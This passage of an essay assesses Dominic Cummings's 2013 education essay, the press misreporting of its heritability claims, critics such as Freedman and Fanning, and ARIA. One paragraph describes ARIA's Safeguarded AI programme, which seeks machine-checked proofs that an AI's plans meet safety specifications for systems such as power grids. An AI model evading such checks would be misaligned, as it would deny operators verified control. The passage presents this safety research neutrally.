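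The government promised the new agency £800 million in March 2020, while Cummings was still chief adviser. He left that December. Ministers and other officials then designed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Parliament created it by an Act of 2022. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, recruited eight programme directors from about 400 applicants by asking them how they would change the world with £50 million of public money. Cummings can claim credit for the idea and for pushing it politically, but Gur and his directors chose what to fund.

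Their choices include AI safety. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million, about 7% of the sum the government first promised the agency. Its researchers want to write a mathematical model of whatever an AI will control, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. The AI would have to supply a proof that its plan obeys the statement, and a much simpler program would check the proof. The operators would not need to understand how the AI reached its plan, but they would depend on the model of the grid, because a proof about an inaccurate model guarantees little about the real one.

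### Better people or better incentives?

Scientific training does seem to improve some judgements. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, volunteers who had about an hour of training in probability predicted roughly 10% more accurately than untrained volunteers. But Tetlock scored every forecast, and the volunteers had nothing to gain from a wrong one. Ministers rarely get a score, and a mistaken policy may help them politically for years before anybody notices.

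Angela Merkel, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, shows how politics can outweigh scientific training. As German chancellor, she extended the lives of the country's nuclear power stations in 2010. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 changed public opinion but not the physics of German reactors. Within days, and shortly before an important state election, Merkel suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors shut down.

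Sam Freedman, who worked closely with Cummings as an education adviser, makes the general case in two articles. In *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, he accepts many of Cummings's complaints, including that the civil service moves generalists between jobs too often and keeps specialists away from decisions. Lord Fulton's official report made similar criticisms in 1968. Freedman thinks these problems have persisted because the arrangement suits politicians, who have too little time in office to have any use for a civil service built for slow, expert work. A minister typically lasts about two years, and only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 stayed until the end of that parliament.

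Freedman's best evidence comes from the department itself. Cummings understood randomised trials and called for them in education, yet according to Freedman no policy that either man worked on there was properly evaluated this way, because ministers introduced them nationally without a pilot. They had put so much money and reputation into academies, state schools that run outside local authority control, that nobody could consider that academies might not work. Bald doubts trials for a different reason, because teachers always know which method they are using and so no classroom trial can be blind. That weakens a trial without making it useless, since assigning schools at random still prevents the keenest ones from all choosing the new method.

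Freedman would therefore constrain ministers first. He suggests that they should pilot every non-emergency policy and have it independently evaluated before introducing it nationally. Parliament similarly protected ARIA, the most durable of Cummings's proposals, from the sort of politician Freedman describes. The agency's Act prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

In *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022), Freedman argues that Cummings blames failure on fools and obstructive officials, so he looks for a few geniuses to free from the rules. Cummings wanted to lift nearly all restrictions on academies, including those on profit and unqualified teachers, and judge the schools by exam results. He also wanted to abolish every GCSE except English and mathematics, because schools spent so much time drilling pupils for them. Freedman considered how ordinary schools would behave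 and replied that they would devote their whole timetable to the two remaining exams, which is the kind of unintended consequence Cummings warns about in the essay.

HuffPost's *Some Thoughts on Dominic Cummings and Regulatory Impossibilities* finds the same gap in the essay. Cummings asks for a regulator that "deals promptly with failure" and lets successful schools expand. HuffPost objects that no regulator can do this, because somebody has to manage the system above the individual school, and Cummings says little about who would, beyond hoping that schools will form chains. HuffPost was partly right, since in 2014 the government appointed regional commissioners to deal with failing academies, adding a layer of management the essay had left out. HuffPost is less fair in treating him as a believer in markets for everything. The Dublin Review of Books notes that he rejects the formula "public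 bad, private good" because he thinks much of the private sector is badly run too.

Even a competent government has to choose between people who want different things. In his Dublin Review of Books essay, Bryan Fanning calls Cummings an epistocrat, meaning someone who wants those who know best to rule, and accuses him of trying to shield policy from unqualified voters. ARIA already faced this problem in 2025, when the campaign organisation ETC Group attacked it for funding experiments in solar geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. The group says the experiments break international agreements. A physicist's estimate of how much a method would cool the planet doesn't settle who may take the risk on everybody's behalf.

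Fanning's charge goes too far in one respect, because Cummings has often preferred voters to insiders. He ran a referendum campaign, and in *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (2026) he defends the result on the grounds that it made MPs responsible again for decisions that had moved to Brussels and Whitehall. He wants to take power from the officials and politicians who stand between voters and the government they elect. He still faces the difficulty that voters disagree with one another.

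### The diagnosis in 2026

Cummings repeats much of the 2013 diagnosis in that post, published in May 2026. He still thinks Whitehall excludes talent "on principle" and keeps power within a "closed caste". He says that in Downing Street he helped to set up an Office for Talent, to ease immigration for skilled people, and began bringing exceptional recruits into government. After he left, prime ministers lost interest, and some of the recruits went to companies such as Anthropic. His explanation is now closer to Freedman's, since he blames MPs and prime ministers for refusing to use the authority they have. Freedman had also complained that Cummings's models of success came from the American military or one-party states. Cummings answers a related objection, that Singapore is too small to teach Britain anything, by pointing out that Deng Xiaoping applied its lessons to China. This answers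 the objection about size but not Freedman's complaint, because China is also a one-party state.

Cummings has changed his mind more about which people to look for. In 2013 he wanted leaders who knew mathematics and had a grasp of many fields, though he also asked for courage. Now he writes that a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, needs extraordinary character but not extraordinary intelligence, and that Westminster overrates intelligence as a means of getting things done. He says Britain's revival is "not mainly a technocratic project" but a spiritual one. He also expects less from retraining the people already in charge. He predicts that four years of serious government, together with AI, would leave more than 95% of the political class he despises retired or replaced.

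## How the essay was received in 2013 and after 2019

Most people who heard about the essay when it came out in October 2013 heard that a government adviser thought genes mattered more than teachers. They got this from The Guardian's news story, *Genetics outweighs teaching, Gove adviser tells his boss* (2013). Most of the story is about other subjects, including weak mathematics teaching, degrees of doubtful value, and the billions that Cummings thought Labour had wasted on Sure Start, its programme for children under school age. It mentions genes briefly near the top and in two paragraphs near the end. Crosswaite and Asbury (2016), in *Mr Cummings clearly does not understand the science of genetics*, found that genes take up even less of the essay, only five of its 237 pages.

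### What Cummings wrote and what newspapers reported

In those pages Cummings complains that people in education ignore genetics. His main source is Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, whom he had invited to the department to brief ministers and officials.

Plomin's team studies twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins get more similar marks than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest version of the method doubles the difference between the two correlations, so if identical twins' marks correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability is 2 × 0.3, or 60%. The method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal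 twins in ways that affect their marks.

Cummings cited heritabilities of 70% for phonics, 60–70% for reading and mathematics in primary school and at 12, and 60% for GCSEs in English, mathematics and science. Crosswaite and Asbury checked these figures against the research and found them accurate, except that GCSE heritability varies between 50 and 60% by subject. In *Strong Genetic Influence on a UK Nationwide Test of Educational Achievement*, Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2013) estimated GCSE heritability at 58% for the compulsory core subjects, in a sample of 11,117 twins aged 16.

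The Guardian reported instead that "as much as 70% of a child's performance is genetically derived". It also said Cummings maintained that performance depended mainly on genes and IQ "rather than the quality of teaching", a claim Crosswaite and Asbury say he did not make. The newspaper amended the story the same day, but only to correct a figure about public spending.

Other outlets repeated the claim. Gander (2013), in *Michael Gove adviser says genetics are more important than teaching*, presented it the next day as Cummings's own statement. LabourList's *The right wing militant tendency driving education policy* (2013) said Cummings thought results were about genetics and not teaching, and described his work as a "250-word report". Kevin Brennan, Labour's shadow schools minister, described Cummings's view more accurately. In The Independent's *Michael Gove held talks with 'IQ genes' professor*,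 he objected to the claim that "most variation in performance is due to genetics", which he thought would send a chill down every parent's spine. That wording is close to what Cummings had written.

In a Twitter message to the blogger who wrote *Why Michael Gove's department is confused about genes and education* (2013), Cummings clarified that the 70% referred to the variation in children's performance, not to any one child's performance. He also replied in a Telegraph article, which the Genetic Literacy Project lists under the title "What I actually said about genes, IQ and heritability".

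### Why the difference matters

Suppose that pupils' marks across a country have a variance of 100. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the marks are, whether they are high or low. If genetic differences account for 70 of the 100, and differences in homes, schools and luck for the other 30, heritability is 70%. (This assumes that the two parts simply add up, which is a simplification.)

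If the government improves the worst schools until the environmental part halves to 15, the total variance falls to 85 and heritability rises to 70/85, or about 82%. Genes then account for a larger share of the remaining differences, even though teaching may have improved every pupil's results. Thompson (2013) gives the reverse case in *Heritability estimates and the analysis of variance*. If Britain closed its state schools, heritability would probably fall, because some children would get superb schooling and many would get none.

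"Genetics outweighs teaching" therefore uses a share of the differences between pupils to measure how much teaching helps them. The comparison is meaningless for a single child. The blogger whom Cummings corrected likened it to asking whether a rectangle's area is due more to its height or its length.

*Educational genetics*, an essay from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, points out that Cummings called heritability "a population statistic" and expected it to rise if schools succeeded in spreading opportunity. But high heritability is not by itself a sign of good schools. Equally bad schools could also raise it, because they too would reduce the differences in environment between pupils.

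Cummings also wrote, in a passage that Thompson reproduces, that good schools would raise averages but "increase gaps between those of different abilities". The arithmetic in the example does not support this, because the genetic part stayed at 70 and the overall spread of marks shrank. Gaps between abilities would grow only if the ablest pupils gained more from good teaching than the others. That is plausible, but showing it would require evidence about teaching, which heritability figures don't provide.

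### The dispute over genes

The Guardian columnist Polly Toynbee accused Cummings of claiming that "70 percent of cognitive capacity is genetic", which made teaching insignificant. John Gillott, who quotes her in BioNews, points out that Cummings made no such claim. Her paraphrase soon circulated as a quotation. In the post *Of nature and nurture*, Read regrets how poorly the media understand the subject, but attributes the quotation to Cummings's report.

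Toynbee admitted that she was not qualified to interpret genetic research and consulted Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Wealth more heritable than genes*, Jones told her that Cummings had badly misinterpreted Plomin, since the 70% figure describes populations, not individuals. He added that the Welsh had grown two inches taller since the 1950s with no change in their DNA. Jones was right about heritability, but Cummings had made the same point about populations himself. In a later radio discussion with Plomin, Jones admitted that he had commented in print without reading what Cummings had written. He also largely accepted that test scores have a heritability of 50–70%.

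The critics had a better case on social class. Cummings complained that people "almost universally assume" that gaps between rich and poor children aged three to five have an environmental cause. In *Genes and IQ*, Ball (2014) warily read another passage, on page 74, as raising the possibility that poor children do worse because they are born less able.

Plomin's figures can't show that genes cause the gap in marks between rich and poor pupils. Suppose the marks in a country have a variance of 100 and a heritability of 70%, which leaves 30 of the variance for the environment. If the richer and poorer halves of its pupils differ by ten marks on average, entirely because of their surroundings, each half's average is five marks from the overall mean. That adds 5², or 25, to the variance, which fits within the 30. A class gap of ten marks, which is a full standard deviation, could therefore be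 wholly environmental. Jones told Toynbee that moving to an affluent home raises a working-class child's IQ by 15 points, which is also one standard deviation. Cummings was entitled to say that nobody should rule genes out, but nothing he cited shows that they explain much of the gap.

In *C is for complexity*, the sociologist Maurizio Meloni rejects dividing influence between genes and environment, arguing that surroundings help determine which genes are active. He describes experiments in which rat pups whose mothers often licked them developed a different response to stress, through chemical changes that regulate their genes. Giving neglected pups to more attentive mothers could reverse the damage. Meloni concludes that the intelligence genes Cummings and Plomin have in mind may not exist.

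The rat experiments show that biology is not destiny, but Plomin did not say that it was. Twin studies also do not require a single gene for intelligence, since thousands of variants with tiny effects would produce the same correlations. Meloni is more persuasive when he warns against moving quickly from such findings to policy. He criticizes Plomin and Kathryn Asbury, who had just written a book on genetics and education, more harshly than he does Cummings, because they are scientists.

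Asbury defended the research in a Spectator article, *Genes do influence children, and acknowledging that can make schools better*, arguing that genes strongly influence the differences between children but "determine nothing". No child learns to read without being taught, whatever their DNA, but genes affect how quickly and how well they learn. Plomin told The Independent that he had presented evidence of substantial genetic influence on differences in achievement, and that Gove had asked good questions, but that he did not know whether Gove agreed.

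Ed West went further and defended Cummings himself. In *Intelligence is just another privilege you inherited from mummy and daddy*, West says that Cummings had used an accurate definition of heritability. He also argues that clever people who recognise their luck should feel they owe something to others, as the rich once did. The left-wing blogger whom Cummings corrected reached a similar conclusion, arguing that if children are born with different potential, the sensible policy is to nurture all of them, since nobody can pick the ablest by their parents' class.

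Gillott thought it was wrong to call Cummings or Plomin a genetic determinist, but also that their hopes for "personalised education" based on DNA went far beyond what anyone knew. Later research supports his caution. Geneticists can now add up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict how long someone will stay in education. According to a meta-analysis quoted in *No, heritability will not tell you anything about education policy*, only about 30% of that prediction comes from direct genetic effects. Much of the rest reflects environment, partly because parents who pass on the variants also tend to provide a different kind of home. A school that used these predictions to tailor its lessons would largely be sorting children by family background.

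### What Guardian readers wrote

The Guardian story drew 3,008 comments, compared with 1,161 for a story eight days later about a Liberal Democrat attack on Gove's reforms. Crosswaite and Asbury analysed 800 of the 3,008, taken in blocks from nine of the comment pages. One researcher read all 800 and recorded whether each supported or opposed Cummings, in general and on four topics. A second researcher independently coded 80 of them as a check.

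| Subject of the comment | Opposed Cummings | Supported Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| His position in general | 41% | 4% |
| Genetics | 23% | 7% |
| Quality of teaching | 5% | 2.5% |
| Government programmes | 2% | 0.5% |
| Higher education | 1% | 0.6% |

Genetics attracted the most opposition and the most support of the four topics. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one on genetics, compared with ten to one on Cummings's position in general, so some readers who disliked him may have accepted the science. Another 54 comments, or 6.8%, mentioned Nazis or eugenics, nearly always to attack him. Few commenters seemed to have read the essay.

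The figures for genetics are more reliable than the 41%. The two researchers agreed well on which comments opposed Cummings's views on genetics, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For general opposition they scored only 0.26. The sample was people who chose to comment on a provocative headline in a left-leaning newspaper, so it can't show what the public thought. Asbury was also Plomin's co-author, and therefore a party to the dispute. But the study also criticizes Cummings, calling his account of the research rather narrow and lacking in nuance.

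### Reviews of the whole essay

Nick Pearce, then director of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-of-centre think tank, regretted that an argument about genes had drawn attention away from a "wide and stimulating" essay. In his review, which the University of Bath later republished, he traced its main idea to C. P. Snow, who had complained in the 1950s that scientists and literary intellectuals in Britain no longer understood each other. Cummings replaced the literary intellectuals with politicians and officials and added an admiration for highly trained Asian governments, a combination that a friend of Pearce's called "CP Snow in Singapore".

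Pearce also used the essay to explain Gove, who he thought had put the left on the defensive over schools. He thought both men wanted to control things from the centre while also believing in spreading decisions among many people. In his view, Cummings had kept the breadth of a Renaissance education but dropped its concern with citizenship. Even so, he advised Labour to use the essay as a prompt to work out its own view of what education was for.

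John Bald wrote on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative supporters, that the essay read like an answer to the exam question "Write down everything you know". He liked its frankness, especially the admission that some free schools would fail, but thought Cummings was too devoted to randomised trials. He pointed out that surgeons adopted anaesthesia and antisepsis because of what they saw in practice, but the benefits of both were large enough to see without a trial. Nearly half of Joseph Lister's amputation patients died before he began using antiseptics, compared with about one in seven afterwards. Few teaching methods make such an obvious difference, so trials are more useful in schools.

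Other reviewers reacted to the essay's style as much as its argument. Evans wrote in Philosophy for Life that the essay sometimes read like the work of someone who had stayed up all night watching TED talks. A hostile HuffPost review, *Advocating Eugenics in the UK Department of Education*, complained of name-dropping in the first four pages.

### Rereading the essay after 2019

Pearce had second thoughts about his review before Cummings reached Downing Street. He republished it after the referendum campaign, apparently in the summer of 2016, with a note saying that he had been "too generous" and had got some of it wrong, though he did not say which parts. He stood by his comparison of Gove with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that political authority rests on the power to decide, and thought recent events had made it more apt.

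Once Cummings was running much of Johnson's government, readers went to the essay to find out what he would do. The reviewer in City Journal, an American conservative magazine, treated it as a possible programme and compared Cummings with Andrew Yang, a technology entrepreneur who was running for US president. The reviewer endorsed the call for scientifically literate leaders and credited Gove's department with starting to act on the essay, for example by bringing coding into schools. He was much less favourable on genetics. He claimed that Plomin wanted to steer children into careers based on inborn traits, but in 2013 Plomin and Asbury were proposing well-resourced schools that personalised learning for every pupil.

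Kernohan, who wrote for the higher education website Wonkhe, dismissed the essay and thought it had given Cummings a "largely undeserved reputation" as a thinker about education. He pointed out that Cummings attacks educational fads while proposing a curriculum built around problems, itself a long-standing fad. He also mocked the prediction that a "tsunami" of online courses would eliminate weaker degrees. That prediction has held up poorly, since millions of people have taken online courses but British universities have kept filling conventional degrees.

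The intellectual historian Stefan Collini wrote about Cummings in the Guardian in February 2020 and, according to Fanning's essay in the Dublin Review of Books, likened the 2013 essay to Machiavelli's *The Prince*. The comparison suits the passages on leadership that Fanning quotes, in which the best leaders are "fast, fluid, unpredictable" and see how to win without fighting. Reviewers in 2013 had paid little attention to these passages, which mattered more once Cummings was advising a prime minister.

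Genetics came up again in the same month. Cummings had advertised on his blog for unusual recruits. One recruit, Andrew Sabisky, resigned after journalists found that he had proposed enforced contraception to prevent an underclass and had claimed that black Americans have lower average IQs. The Conversation's *Is dangerous thinking about race and IQ* connects his appointment with earlier remarks on intelligence by Johnson and Cummings. Fanning connects Cummings with the eugenics of H. G. Wells, who imagined a state that stopped "inferior" people from having children.

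Fanning's best evidence is a 2014 post on Cummings's blog. Cummings saw no obvious reason why rich people should not select eggs for high predicted IQ, and he wanted the National Health Service to pay for anyone else who wished to do the same. The post goes well beyond the essay, which had reported Plomin's statistics. But it also differs greatly from Wells and Sabisky's proposals, because parents would choose for themselves and the state would not forbid anyone to have children.

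### What reviewers made of AI

Reviewers in both periods paid little attention to the passages on AI. In 2013 Thompson came closest to discussing them when he described a footnote on Entropica, the program in which Wissner-Gross tested his theory of intelligence. Entropica had played games, traded financial instruments and solved parts of intelligence tests, but Thompson was not convinced these results followed from general principles of thermodynamics. He also estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on only 20 watts, and thought computers might not be able to model it until after 2020. A supercomputer passed that speed in 2018, though it drew several million watts. Thompson was interested in computers mainly as tools for scientists, and he did not ask what would happen if they became more intelligent than people.

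The later reviewers had more reason to discuss the dangers of AI, since Cummings had by then written about them at length on his blog. City Journal mentioned AI once, in a list with climate change and the rise of China. Kernohan saw a resemblance to the "neo-reactionaries", a group of anti-democratic writers, and counted the alignment researcher Yudkowsky among them, though Yudkowsky has rejected that movement. The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer disputed the comparison of brains with computers but did not discuss how AI might be controlled.

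Fanning counted 77 references to algorithms in the essay and called Cummings an evangelist for AI as an instrument of government. He noted that the January 2020 job advertisement came with a reading list on data science and AI. He worried that officials with such tools would stop listening to voters, but did not consider whether the officials could control the tools.
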